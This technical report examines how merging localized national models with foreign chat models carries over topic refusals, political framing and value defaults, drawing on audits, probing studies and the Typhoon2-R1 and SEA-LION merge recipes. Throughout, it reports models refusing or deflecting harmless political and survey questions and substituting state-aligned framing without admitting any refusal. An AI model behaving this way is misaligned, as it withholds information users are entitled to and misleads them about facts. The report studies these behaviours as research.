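The most common technique was substitution. Models described tanks on a Beijing avenue as a military parade and a detention facility as a vocational training centre. Such answers contain no refusal wording, so a keyword detector that found 73 percent of explicit refusals found only 4.6 percent of the state-aligned framing. The median answer also grew from 203 characters in the oldest Qwen model to 806 in the newest, so a test that treats short answers as evasive would miss the change too.

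Three human experts agreed almost perfectly on which responses were refusals, but much less on which ones used state-aligned framing. The AI judge found only 44 percent of the framing that a majority of the experts identified, so the true rates are probably higher. The Qwen generations also differ in size and architecture, and four models are too few to establish a trend. Still, the rise from 4.8 to 33.0 percent is large enough to matter when choosing among them.

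Language can also change how a model avoids a request. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models deflected 23 percent of political requests, compared with 2 percent in English. In these deflections, the models recommended official channels or gave heavily qualified help without refusing. The gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about other countries was about 42 points smaller in Chinese than in English, but part of that apparent openness disappears when deflections also count as failures to help.

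### Restrictions in the weights and filters on the service

A company that hosts a model can use a filter to block questions before they reach the model. The filter runs on the company's servers, so people who download the weights do not get it. A merge can transfer only the behaviour that training has put into the weights.

Audits that use a company's own service can mix the service's filtering with the model's own answers. For some of Ko's questions, the service hosting Qwen3 Max returned an error instead of an answer, which suggests a filter. For others, the model replied that Taiwan was an inalienable part of China, so removing the filter would not have made the model neutral.

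Kimi K3's results give a rough idea of how much a provider's filter can lower compliance. The provider blocked 55 of the 200 prompts that Quelle and colleagues based on facts critical of China. Kimi complied with 24 percent of the 200, compared with 88 percent on uncontroversial facts. If it had complied with every blocked prompt, its rate would have risen only to about 52 percent. At least 36 points of the 64-point gap must therefore have another cause, such as the weights or hidden instructions from the provider.

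Liu and colleagues also counted blocks by the hosting platform as refusals, so their 86.1 percent figure may overstate how much refusal a merge could carry over. They note that the gap between China and other countries also appears in the two open-weight models, Llama and Qwen. But they report the two together, and the closed American models show a gap as well, so this is only modest evidence that Qwen's weights contain the restriction.

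The evidence on R1 is stronger. Naseh and colleagues found that its restrictions remained when people ran the model privately, outside DeepSeek's service. According to Ko, they also found that the restrictions passed to models distilled from R1, meaning models trained to imitate its outputs.

Foreign restrictions can also enter a localized model through distillation. Merging requires matching architectures, but distillation needs only the original model's answers, so a restriction could pass from one developer's model family to another's. If a team then used the distilled model as a donor, the weight difference could include the restriction even though the donor's name and architecture suggested a different country of origin. Teams adapting a model should therefore find out which models generated a donor's training data.

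These audits tested finished chat models, so the restrictions they found may come from pretraining and not be in the chat vector. Yang and colleagues found that prompting in Chinese raised the rate of state-aligned framing from 5.9 to 16.0 percent. It also raised the rate in the two Western models, from 1.6 to 6.4 percent. Chinese-language training text could explain the increase, but Yang and colleagues point out that they can't tell from the language effect whether pretraining or post-training is responsible. To find out what a chat vector would add, a team can put the same questions to the pretrained checkpoint, phrased as text to continue, and compare its answers with the chat model's.

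### What Western models bring

Western models can have topic refusals too. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models questions from international values surveys. With all 30 wordings of the instructions, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate how justifiable homosexuality and abortion are, although a rating would not help anyone do harm. The Estonian team added the chat vector from an 8B Llama 3.1 model, so asking their model these two questions would be an easy way to check whether topic refusals came with it.

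Western and other models differ in political framing when they describe people. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in the official languages of the United Nations. They then showed each model its own description in a new conversation and asked how favourably the writer seemed to view the person.

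Western models were relatively positive about figures associated with equality, minority groups, multiculturalism and human rights, and more critical of those associated with Russia, protectionism or nationalization. American models prompted in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models prompted in Chinese were. Because each model graded its own descriptions, some of the differences may come from the grading. Buyl and colleagues decline to say which models are more neutral and doubt that ideological neutrality is possible.

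The developer's country matters less on some other subjects. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire on Swiss policy and compared their answers with those of 184 members of Switzerland's parliament. All the models were to the left of the parliament's centre, and the developer's country did not predict their positions. This doesn't necessarily contradict Buyl and colleagues, because an American and a Chinese model may agree about a Swiss minimum wage and still describe a Hong Kong activist very differently. Agreement on economic policy is therefore weak evidence of what a merge would do to answers about national history.

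The language of the prompt can also matter more than the model. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) tested 11 models on 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination, the model wrote passages arguing for one side, arguing against it, and following a neutral brief. The researchers then placed the neutral passages on a scale between the two sides. Language accounted for 62 percent of the systematic variation in that position, and the choice of model for 12 percent. But only 12 percent of the total variation was systematic, and the rest came mostly from the wording of individual prompts.

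An AI judge also compared how well each model argued opposing sides. It rated 14.5 percent of the pairs as uneven, most often on gender, immigration and climate change, and all 11 models leaned the same way. Where models from different developers share a default, switching donors will probably not remove it. A localizing team also has to run its tests in the national language, because English results may not apply there.

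### What questionnaires can and cannot measure

In a second test, Barmettler had eight leading models vote yes or no on 48 real Swiss referendums after reading summaries from the government's official booklets. On the questionnaire, these models had agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it took in the votes.

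Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, whether they were progressive or conservative, which looked more like a habit than an ideology. Mistral's model gave the same answer in all four of Switzerland's national languages only half the time, while GPT-5.4 did so 98 percent of the time. A merge that moved a model's questionnaire score to the left might not change its advice on an actual law.

The instructions that come with a questionnaire also affect what it measures. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, asked ten models to answer a 24-question values survey as an average person from each of 20 countries. Both American and Chinese models matched American survey answers better than Chinese answers. This method measures how well a model imitates a country's people when asked to, not which values it uses when a parent asks for advice without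 mentioning a country.

Nguyen and Ahmad tested how stable such measurements are. They asked models ten survey questions in English, varying the tone and wording of the instructions and the random seed (the number that sets the randomness in a model's answers). For each model and question, they added the spread of answers across seeds to the spread across wordings, then divided by the spread between models. A ratio above 1 means the noise in one model's answers exceeds the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units on a standard map of cultural values, about the distance between some countries. A small shift after a merge could therefore be noise, and a team would need to repeat the test with many wordings before and after the merge to tell.

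### AceGPT and the values that localization may not change

Nguyen and Ahmad also tested AceGPT, a model that institutions in Saudi Arabia and China adapted for Arabic. It refused the question about national pride, so it had no valid position on the map. When they substituted the midpoint of the scale for the missing answer, AceGPT was closest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern or North African country nearby. This suggests that adapting a model to a language does not necessarily give it the values of the people who speak it.

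This result is fragile. The position depends on an answer that AceGPT never gave, and Nguyen and Ahmad present it only as an illustration. On the abortion question, the noise in AceGPT's answers was more than five times the spread between models. Nguyen and Ahmad asked everything in English, so they could not tell how AceGPT would answer an Arabic speaker. They also didn't test the foreign model AceGPT was built on, so AceGPT may have moved closer to Arab survey answers and still ended up far from them.

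If localization did leave AceGPT's values mostly unchanged, a merge would have little re-alignment to undo. To check whether the values changed, testers would need to ask the same questions in Arabic of both AceGPT and the foreign model it was built from.

Other Arabic-oriented models may lose more in a merge. In the comparison by Buyl and colleagues, Jais, from the United Arab Emirates, and Silma, from Saudi Arabia, were at the conservative and nationalist end of the range, far from the Western models. That test used descriptions of political figures in several languages, including Arabic where the model supported it, which avoided two of the problems with the AceGPT result. Averaging a model like these with a Western one could weaken defaults that differ from the Western model's.

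## Where values sit inside a model

An audit of a finished chat model measures the combined effect of pretraining and post-training, but a chat vector adds only the effect of post-training. If a Llama model ranks freedom above family because of the text Meta pretrained it on, a model localized from it may do the same whether or not the chat vector is added. Adding the vector does import any hedging about abortion that the Llama model learned in Meta's post-training.

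Researchers can tell the two apart by giving the same test to a developer's pretrained and instruct checkpoints. They can also post-train a model themselves and watch when its answers change, or measure activity inside the network. None of the studies below merged a localized model, so any conclusions about merging are inferred from their results.

### Values learned from raw text

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied reward models, which score possible answers during preference training. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. The researchers gave ten reward models built on Llama or Google's Gemma questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked hundreds of possible one-word answers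 by score. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual success and ability higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models favoured words such as "love" and "friends".

The same split appeared in the instruct checkpoints of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 and in the pretrained checkpoints they were built from, so it began before either company's post-training.

It was also hard to remove. Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. In one pair, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Closing most of the gap took about 100,000 preference pairs or more, and a Qwen-based model still differed from both after that many. One-word answers are a narrow test, and a model that puts "freedom" first may still give balanced advice about caring for a parent. But if defaults like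 these come from pretraining, leaving out the chat vector won't remove them, and re-aligning the model to national values with a few thousand preference pairs may not remove them either. In that case, the choice of foreign model would matter more than the merge coefficient.

*DailyDilemmas* (2024) offers similar evidence about culture by comparing the pretrained and instruct checkpoints of Llama 3 70B on everyday moral dilemmas. Their preferences for traditional values differed little (3.64 percent for the pretrained model and 0.08 percent for the instruct model), and both models resembled English-speaking countries. The paper suggests this may be because both stages of training draw mostly on Western sources. If so, post-training had little to change, and the chat vector should contain little of this cultural default.

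### How far instruction tuning moves values

Other measurements show larger changes. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put questions from the World Values Survey to 106 models and converted the answers into scores for ten values, including tradition, security and self-direction. They placed the models on a two-dimensional map with about 95,000 human respondents. For the Llama and Qwen families, they measured how far each checkpoint was from the centre of the human answers, and how much that distance changed with instruction tuning:

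| Generation | Model sizes (billions of weights) | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 and 13 | 0.16–0.18 |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 and 3 | 1.3–1.5 |
| First Qwen | 1.8 to 14 | 0.1–0.8 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.5 to 14 | 0.5–3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 to 14 | 0.4–3.5 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 | 1.4–8.2 |

Llama 3.1 8B's distance from the human centre rose from 1.7 to 7.7, while Qwen3 8B's fell from 5.6 to 1.8.

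A model can also move a long way while its distance from the human centre barely changes, for example by crossing to the other side. For Qwen2.5 7B, the distance changed by only 0.4, but the angle to the human centre changed by 55.5 degrees. If both angles are measured from the same line, the model moved about 4.0 units. The same calculation gives about 6.1 units for Llama 3.2 3B, so the apparent drop after Llama 3.1 may not be real. Llama 2 still barely moved, at about 0.2 units. Reducing ten values to two dimensions also distorts distances, so the table is better evidence that Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 differ than that one Qwen generation moved slightly further than another.

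Huang and colleagues took their chat vector from Llama 2, whose instruction tuning hardly changed its position on this map. The Estonian team took theirs from Llama 3.1 8B, which moved the most of any Llama model. Newer chat vectors may therefore shift a localized model's value defaults more than results from the first ones suggest.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to shift each of the ten values in two instruct models, using prompts, step-by-step reasoning, fine-tuning and preference training. They counted a shift only if it was comparable to the differences between countries. Prompts alone were enough for most values. Only tradition in Qwen2.5 7B did not shift under any method, and they classify it as locked in by pretraining. Merging in the same company's chat model probably wouldn't change it much. Values that a reworded prompt can shift are less likely to stay the same when a merge adds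 all of a developer's post-training.

### When post-training sets a value

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, post-trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and saved copies during training. They asked each copy 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning had a large effect, and its direction depended on the data. Training the three-billion-weight Llama model on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between people and an OpenAI model, made neutral answers about immigration 38 percentage points more likely. Nearly all of that change came in the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, barely changed the share of neutral answers but made supportive ones 15 points more likely. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow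 instructions, but training on them also shifted the model's stance on immigration.

Preference training on two popular datasets usually changed less. Bhatia and colleagues call its effect minimal, but some of their results were larger than that. On climate change, one method made supportive answers 27 points more likely. They attribute the generally small effects to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in style and tended to take similar positions. When they wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides, direct preference optimization (DPO) made supportive answers about immigration 53 points more likely. A different method, which penalizes departures from the starting model, changed almost nothing.

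If commercial post-training works similarly, most of the stances in a chat vector come from the fine-tuning stage. A team adapting the model could then import fewer of them by doing its own fine-tuning and borrowing only the changes from the developer's preference stage. This requires a checkpoint from between the two stages. It would not work if the developer had used preference pairs that deliberately contrasted political positions, as a company required to uphold an official line might.

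The finding also suggests that the Estonian model's stances came more from its fine-tuning examples, most of which were in English, than from its English preference data. A team that wants its model to reflect national values should check its fine-tuning examples first, even those that seem unrelated to values.

### Preferences that later training reversed

The closest evidence on averaging comes from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They used American survey questions on which two groups, such as Republicans and Democrats, give different majority answers. They trained models in stages, choosing the mix of the two groups' answers for each, and then scaled down the weight change from the last stage.

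Averaging a localized model with its foreign original does the same thing to the change from localization. Liu and colleagues counted how many answers that had matched the favoured party switched to the other party's answer. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B after two stages of training:

| Preference after the first stage | Preference after the last stage | Answers that switched (%) |
|---|---|---|
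| Republican | Republican | 0 |
| Democratic | Democratic | 1 |
| Neutral | Republican | 11 |
| Neutral | Democratic | 13 |
| Democratic | Republican | 48 |
| Republican | Democratic | 59 |

Two models could both give mostly Democratic answers before the change, yet one would keep nearly all of them while the other lost more than half. Testing a localized model before a merge therefore can't show how well its values will survive. Training history also matters. With three stages of training, reversed preferences were again among the least stable, although the rates were lower in one direction (57 percent for models that had gone from Republican to Democratic and 21 percent for the reverse).

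Suppose a ministry retrains a foreign chat model to give the opposite answer on a dozen moral questions. These results suggest that averaging could bring back the foreign developer's answer on many of them. Answers on which the ministry and the developer already agreed should hardly change. The results apply less directly to adding a chat vector, which leaves the localization at full strength. The experiments also used multiple-choice questions and a first stage of training much smaller than a foreign developer's post-training.

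The training method affects how much of an old preference remains. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mix of answers removed the earlier preference, no matter how strong it had been. DPO on an even mix left the preference mostly in place, and it took a clear majority of opposing answers to cancel a strong preference. A team re-aligning a foreign chat model should probably start with supervised fine-tuning, although averaging weights could still weaken the new values.

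### Reading a direction

Testing a model's answers can't show whether post-training removed a political association or only stopped the model from expressing it, so researchers look at the activity inside the network. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Researchers treat each list as the coordinates of a point and check whether two kinds of text produce points in different places.

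Suppose the list had only two numbers, and tweets by Democratic politicians averaged (1, 3) while those by Republican politicians averaged (4, 3). The line from the first average to the second is a direction, and only the first number changes along it. A new sentence at (3, 5) would be two thirds of the way along this direction towards the Republican average. In a real model, researchers often find the direction by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two kinds of text apart.

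A probe can be accurate without revealing much. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) trained probes to distinguish prompts about subjects sensitive in China from matched prompts about other subjects. They were 100 percent accurate, but so were probes that distinguished food from technology, and even probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. With only 48 prompts and thousands of numbers for each, some boundary almost always separates the two groups. Frank also ran a better test, which left one sensitive subject out of the training and then tested the probe on it. In eight models, average accuracy on the omitted subjects was between 94 and 100 percent at the best layer.

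Even then, the model may not use the information when it generates text. Researchers test this by steering, which means changing the model's activity along a direction during generation. If the text changes in the expected way, the direction affects the output.

### Partisanship before and after post-training

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) used these methods on Llama 3.1 8B, training probes on the instruct checkpoint's activity as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At one layer, the resulting score ranks a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one about 93.5 percent of the time.

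Tam then gave 84 unfinished sentences to both checkpoints. The pretrained model's scores spanned 1.75, while the instruct model's spanned 0.40. Given "Abortion access in America should be...", the pretrained model continued with "a right, not a privilege", while the instruct model called abortion a complex and sensitive topic and began listing arguments. The pretrained model's political stance varied with the subject of the sentence. It continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the foundation's own voice, and one about a civil liberties group in that group's voice.

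To see what had changed inside, Tam split the activity into 32,768 features, which are patterns that tend to respond to a particular kind of text. The 84 sentences activated 706 different features in the pretrained model but only 244 in the instruct model. Five features responded to recognizably partisan material, such as attacks on Joe Biden or advocacy of progressive laws. They were sometimes active in the pretrained model but never in the instruct model.

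Steering with these features affected the two models differently. When Tam strengthened the anti-Biden feature, the pretrained model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the instruct model still described what the programmes were designed to do. Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but cut its link to the output.

The cut seems incomplete. In earlier work on the instruct model, Tam had strengthened the whole partisan direction instead of a single feature, and the model's text became more partisan, sometimes in favor of the opposite side to the one expected. Whether the structure existed before post-training is also less certain. Tam found the direction in the instruct model and cautions that the pretrained model's scores may not measure partisanship, although the text that model produces is consistent with their doing so. The study covers one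 model, and others may work differently.

The result suggests that Llama 3.1's chat vector carries a habit of presenting several sides more than it carries one party's positions. Many governments would welcome that habit in a public assistant. But a foreign ministry might have trained its model to state the official position on a disputed border, and after the chat vector is merged in, the model might call the dispute complex and list both countries' arguments. It would then be following an American company's norm for discussing the border, even if it didn't repeat American views on it.

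The merged model would keep the associations learned from raw text. At a low merge coefficient, its tendency to give balanced answers may be too weak to control them, and the model could again take whichever side a prompt suggests. Testers should therefore include leading prompts as well as neutral questions.

Probe scores can be misleading. The instruct model's answers were balanced, but its average score was 0.169, slightly on the Republican side. About two thirds of that was a constant that came from the tweets used in the analysis. Most of the rest came from one feature that responds to numbered lists and formal prose, a style more common in the Republican tweets. A team probing a merged model could easily mistake a change in formatting for a change in politics.

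### Political sensitivity and harm refusal

A model that declines to discuss Tiananmen Square and one that declines to explain fraud may use the same apology. To find out whether the two behaviours also share a representation inside the model, Frank compared a direction for political sensitivity about China with one for harmful requests in five models. He used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

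The similarity stayed close to 0 in four of the models: Qwen3-8B, a seven-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1 model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Yi-1.5-9B from the Chinese company 01.AI. The exception was GLM-4-9B, another Chinese model, where it reached 0.93 in the early layers. But it fell to 0.16 at the same depth when Frank used a broader set of political prompts, so the overlap may depend on which subjects the prompts cover.

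Frank also weakened the political signal inside four models to see what depended on it. GLM, DeepSeek and Phi stopped refusing the political questions and did not confuse one historical event with another. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 15 to 17 correct answers out of 32, so this is better evidence that their factual knowledge survived than that the signal had been suppressing much of it.

Qwen3-8B lost facts along with the political signal. In 39 percent of its answers it described the wrong event, for example Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and in another 20 percent it gave the wrong date. Frank puts the rate of invented answers at 72 percent, but that figure seems to include vague replies that didn't address the subject at all. Weakening the harm-refusal signal in the same model produced no wrong events, so general damage from the intervention probably doesn't explain the errors.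 In this model, the representation of a subject as sensitive appears to be entangled with knowledge of the subject.

Yi-1.5-9B shows that a model can recognize a sensitive subject without having a rule against discussing it. Its internal activity differed between sensitive prompts and other prompts, yet it refused none of the sensitive ones in English and few in Chinese. Frank plausibly attributes such rules to post-training but did not compare pretrained and instruct versions of the same model.

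If Frank is right, a localized model may already recognize the subjects that a foreign developer considers sensitive, because it learned to do so from raw text. The chat vector would then only have to supply the rule for refusing those subjects to bring topic refusals back. The separation between the political and safety signals also suggests that a donor could keep its harm refusals and lose its topic refusals. Someone would have to change the donor before merging, because a single merge coefficient can't separate the two kinds of refusal. However, the signals are directions in the model's activations, not its weights, so finding them at right angles doesn't prove that the chat vector divides neatly into a political part and a safety part.

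A team that tried to remove the political rule with Qwen3-8B as the donor could end up with a model that talks freely about Tiananmen but gets the history wrong. If the team measured only refusals, this would look like a success, so it would also have to check the facts in the answers. It would have to repeat the work for each donor, because the political direction from Qwen3-8B had almost no similarity to GLM's and didn't reduce GLM's refusals.

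### Looking for a donor with skills alone

Liu and colleagues tested their trained models on eight general benchmarks and found that performance did not change systematically with the mix of Republican and Democratic answers in the training data. At least for these opinions, two models can have similar skills and opposite preferences. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to import skills without values, because a foreign donor model's skills need not depend on its politics.

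Making a donor that has only the skills is harder, because training data can pass on values even when it doesn't seem to contain any. In another experiment, the same researchers had models with strong preferences answer 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, exam knowledge or school mathematics. They then trained smaller models only on those answers. The smaller models moved towards their teacher's side on the opinion questions, even when they were trained only on its mathematics answers or came from another developer's model family. The effect varied in size and was weakest in a small Qwen3 model. A team that trains its own donor on a foreign model's answers to harmless tasks may still import some of that model's preferences.

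A more targeted approach would be to isolate the values and subtract them. A team could train two copies of the foreign model on the same tasks, but with opposite answers to a set of contested questions. The difference between the copies' weights should consist mostly of those opinions, and the team could use it to adjust the chat vector before adding that vector to the localized model. Ilharco and colleagues reduced toxic text in a similar way. It is unknown whether this would work for a country's contested history, and the example of Qwen3-8B suggests that the subtraction might also remove facts.

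## Released national and regional models that used merging

Several developers have released localized models that were merged with a foreign chat model. Some of their reports describe the merge recipe in enough detail for readers to estimate how much of the foreign post-training was included, and most give skill scores. Model cards, the short descriptions that accompany downloadable weights, usually give much less detail.

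### Typhoon2-R1 and its Chinese donor

SCB 10X, part of the Thai financial group SCBX, had a chat model that was fluent in Thai but weak at problems that need long reasoning. *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (Pipatanakul, Taveekitworachai and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team improved the model by merging it with one from DeepSeek, using about $120 of computing.

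The merge started from Typhoon2 70B, which SCB 10X had localized from Meta's Llama 3.1. The donor was a Llama 3.3 model of the same size that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, including 600,000 reasoning examples written by its R1 model. Meta released Llama 3.3 only as a chat model, so DeepSeek, a Chinese company, added its training to post-training already done by Meta, an American one.

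The recipe has two steps:

1. Fine-tune Typhoon2 on 17,000 reasoning examples generated by R1, Thai translations of about 6,500 of them, and 500 of R1's answers to general Thai prompts.
2. Merge the result with DeepSeek's model using DARE. DeepSeek's share is 75 percent in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, then declines steadily to 12.5 percent in the last.

Pipatanakul and colleagues assumed that earlier layers handle comprehension and abstract thinking, while later layers matter more for fluent Thai. DeepSeek's model makes up nearly two thirds of the mix, averaged over all layers.

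The table gives results on Thai versions of the tests. A reply counts as acceptable Thai if it contains no third language, such as Chinese, and has more Thai than English characters.

| Model | Replies in acceptable Thai (%) | Instruction following (%) | Conversation (out of 10) | Competition mathematics (problems solved out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typhoon2 70B | 98.8 | 81.4 | 7.4 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, not merged | 98.6 | 60.9 | 6.4 | 5 |
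| Merged, not fine-tuned | 90.8 | 58.6 | 5.8 | 6 |
| Typhoon2-R1-70B (both steps) | 96.0 | 75.9 | 7.2 | 14 |
| DeepSeek's model | 19.0 | 74.3 | 6.3 | 12 |

The combination did far better than either step alone. It kept most of Typhoon2's Thai and matched DeepSeek's reasoning, although instruction following fell by more than five points. Reducing DeepSeek's share in the later layers also helped. An earlier trial kept the share at 75 percent in every layer, and only 59.8 percent of replies were in acceptable Thai. The reduction raised this to 87.6 percent.

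The rest of the evaluation covered English versions of these tests, more mathematics, programming, and whether the model reasoned before answering. None of these benchmarks covers politically sensitive subjects, which is a serious gap for this donor because earlier research found that R1's restrictions pass to models distilled from it. The merge also reduces Typhoon2's contribution, including any alignment SCB 10X had done for Thai users, to a quarter in most layers.

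An easy first check would be to measure how often Typhoon2-R1 writes out its reasoning when asked about Taiwan or Tibet. R1 tends to skip its written reasoning when it gives a censored answer, and Pipatanakul and colleagues already had a way to count replies without reasoning. Typhoon2-R1 included reasoning in 99.9 percent of its benchmark replies. If that figure dropped sharply on the Taiwan and Tibet questions, the restrictions would probably have come through the merge.

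They also tried the recipe on a 70-billion-parameter SEA-LION model from Singapore. Its average score across all tests rose from 52.8 to 74.6, and its replies stayed in acceptable Thai about 90 percent of the time. The same donor can therefore be added to another country's model with little extra work, and the donor's restrictions could spread the same way.

### Repeated merging in SEA-LION v3

AI Singapore, a national programme based at the National University of Singapore, merged models at several points while making SEA-LION v3. Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-LION*, describe two versions, one built on Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights and one on Google's Gemma 2 with nine billion. The Llama version went through these stages:

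1. Continued pretraining of Meta's instruct checkpoint on 200 billion tokens, 55 percent of them in Southeast Asian languages.
2. Two rounds of fine-tuning, the first mostly in English and the second mostly in Southeast Asian languages.
3. A first merge, which combined the models from both rounds with the continued-pretrained model.
4. A second merge, which added Meta's original instruct checkpoint, an older SEA-LION model and SuperNova-Lite, a Llama-based chat model from the company Arcee AI.
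5. Preference training on the team's own data.
6. A final merge of the models from stages 4 and 5, with Meta's instruct checkpoint as the base.

Ng and colleagues tested the model after each round of training and each merge, which makes this the most informative record of merging in a released national model:

| Llama version | Southeast Asian average | Tamil language tasks | Thai conversation | English instruction following |
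|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's instruct checkpoint | 41.5 | 15.4 | 54.3 | 77.0 |
| After both rounds of fine-tuning | 59.5 | 44.8 | 47.0 | 78.8 |
| After the first merge | 59.4 | 46.6 | 50.3 | 76.2 |
| After the second merge | 58.0 | 35.4 | 58.9 | 82.6 |
| After preference training | 51.3 | 26.4 | 64.9 | 75.8 |
| Final model | 61.8 | 43.6 | 65.1 | 80.4 |

Continued pretraining had cut the English instruction-following score from 77.0 to about 59. The team's own fine-tuning fully restored it before they merged Meta's model back in. That second merge added another 6 points and raised the Thai conversation score by nearly 9, but it lowered the Tamil task score by 11. The model gained chat skills and lost some of its localization. Ng and colleagues noticed the Tamil loss because they tested for it, but they would have missed a similar loss in how the model discusses regional history.

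The final merge is harder to interpret. Using Meta's checkpoint as the base sounds like another dose of Meta's post-training, but the arithmetic suggests otherwise. Let M be Meta's instruct checkpoint, X the model after the second merge and A the model after preference training. Ng and colleagues gave every model a weight of 1, so a plain sum of the changes is

final model = M + (X − M) + (A − M) = X + A − M

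Since A is X plus the change from preference training, E, this equals M + 2(X − M) + E, which doubles the difference between X and Meta's model. If the merging software instead rescaled the weights to add up to 1, M would cancel out and the result would be the average of X and A. The final model's Tamil score is well above those of X, A and M, which fits doubling better than averaging.

If that is right, the final merge strengthened the effects of the regional training, along with any accidental loss of Meta's refusals. Testing only the component models would also not be enough, because the merged model may show some tendencies more strongly than any of them.

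The Gemma version started from the pretrained checkpoint. The team first merged Google's instruct checkpoint with its own fine-tuned model, using the pretrained checkpoint as the base. With weights of 1 and no rescaling, this is P + C + D, the same as adding Google's chat vector at full strength. The Southeast Asian average rose from 66.7 to 69.3 and the English average from 33.5 to 35.2. Preference training came after this merge, so the team had a chance to change what Google's post-training had brought in. The final merge added another outside chat model, FuseChat, and left the Southeast Asian average almost unchanged.

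Ng and colleagues chose donor models based on licence openness, suitability for merging and performance. They did not list refusals or values as criteria, and their benchmarks measure language understanding, reasoning, knowledge, instruction following and conversation.

### SEA-LION's changes of foreign model

The project has since changed its foreign models more than once. *OPENSEAL* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026) reports that SEA-LION v3.5 also used merges between training stages, but it cites the v3 report for this, so it is not independent evidence. For v4, AI Singapore moved to Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, which it trained on about 500 billion and about 100 billion tokens respectively. Nguyen and colleagues knew of no technical report on v4 when they wrote, so any merging in it is undocumented.

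Of two v4 models with the same national name, one may therefore be built on an American model and the other on a Chinese one. Earlier audits found large differences between Qwen and Western models on Taiwan's status. The two v4 models may not give the same answers on such subjects, and a political test of one version of SEA-LION may not apply to the next.

In September 2026, AI Singapore moved to an American model again for SEA-LION v4.8, which it built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 in two sizes, with 30 billion and 120 billion weights. The team trained the smaller model on 150 billion tokens and the larger on 33.5 billion, kept NVIDIA's vocabulary, and then post-trained both. Finally, it merged the smaller model with Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and the larger with Nemotron 3 Super, each an NVIDIA chat model of the same size.

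*Thomson* included further training after merging, but AI Singapore did none after this merge. If merging with NVIDIA's model diluted the effects of AI Singapore's own post-training, no later training could correct that.

The finished models are clearly better in the region's languages. On AI Singapore's benchmark, SEA-HELM, the larger model averaged 63.4 across seven languages, compared with 49.3 for NVIDIA's original Nemotron 3 Super. Its Burmese score rose from 5.0 to 31.4 and its Tamil score from 21.8 to 56.4. The smaller model averaged 51.6, compared with 46.9 for Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA's chat model built from the same pretrained checkpoint. AI Singapore gave no scores from just before the merge, so there is no way to tell what the merge contributed.

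Two parts of SEA-HELM come closer to measuring values than anything in the v3 report. One tests whether a model can recognize culturally inappropriate prompts and responses, which is different from declining to give an inappropriate response. The larger model's score on this test improved in five languages but fell from 55.2 to 49.3 in Indonesian and from 45.2 to 41.9 in Filipino.

The other is a set of everyday situations, written with native speakers in the Philippines, to which the model has to respond in a culturally suitable way. It is part of the Filipino culture score, which rose from 53.1 to 71.7 in the larger model. This is encouraging evidence that localization can change how a model advises people. Running the same test just before and after the merge with NVIDIA's model would show whether the merge weakened the change, and AI Singapore already has what it needs to do this.

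### A teacher as a second route for values

Most of v4.8's post-training used on-policy distillation, in which a smaller student model learns from a stronger teacher. The teacher was Nemotron 3 Ultra, an NVIDIA model with 550 billion weights. The student writes a response, the teacher computes probabilities for the next token at each point in it, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The team mixed this with ordinary fine-tuning on its own examples.

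The training objective is a quantity called reverse KL divergence. For each position in the text, it is

Σ s(w) ln(s(w) / t(w))

where s(w) and t(w) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token w. Suppose a prompt asks about a border, and the student has learned to call the territory "ours" with probability 0.8 and "disputed" with probability 0.2. The teacher's probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. The penalty is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53. If the student shifts to even odds, the penalty falls to about 0.09. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the pressure is not: wherever teacher and student differ, training pushes the student towards the teacher.

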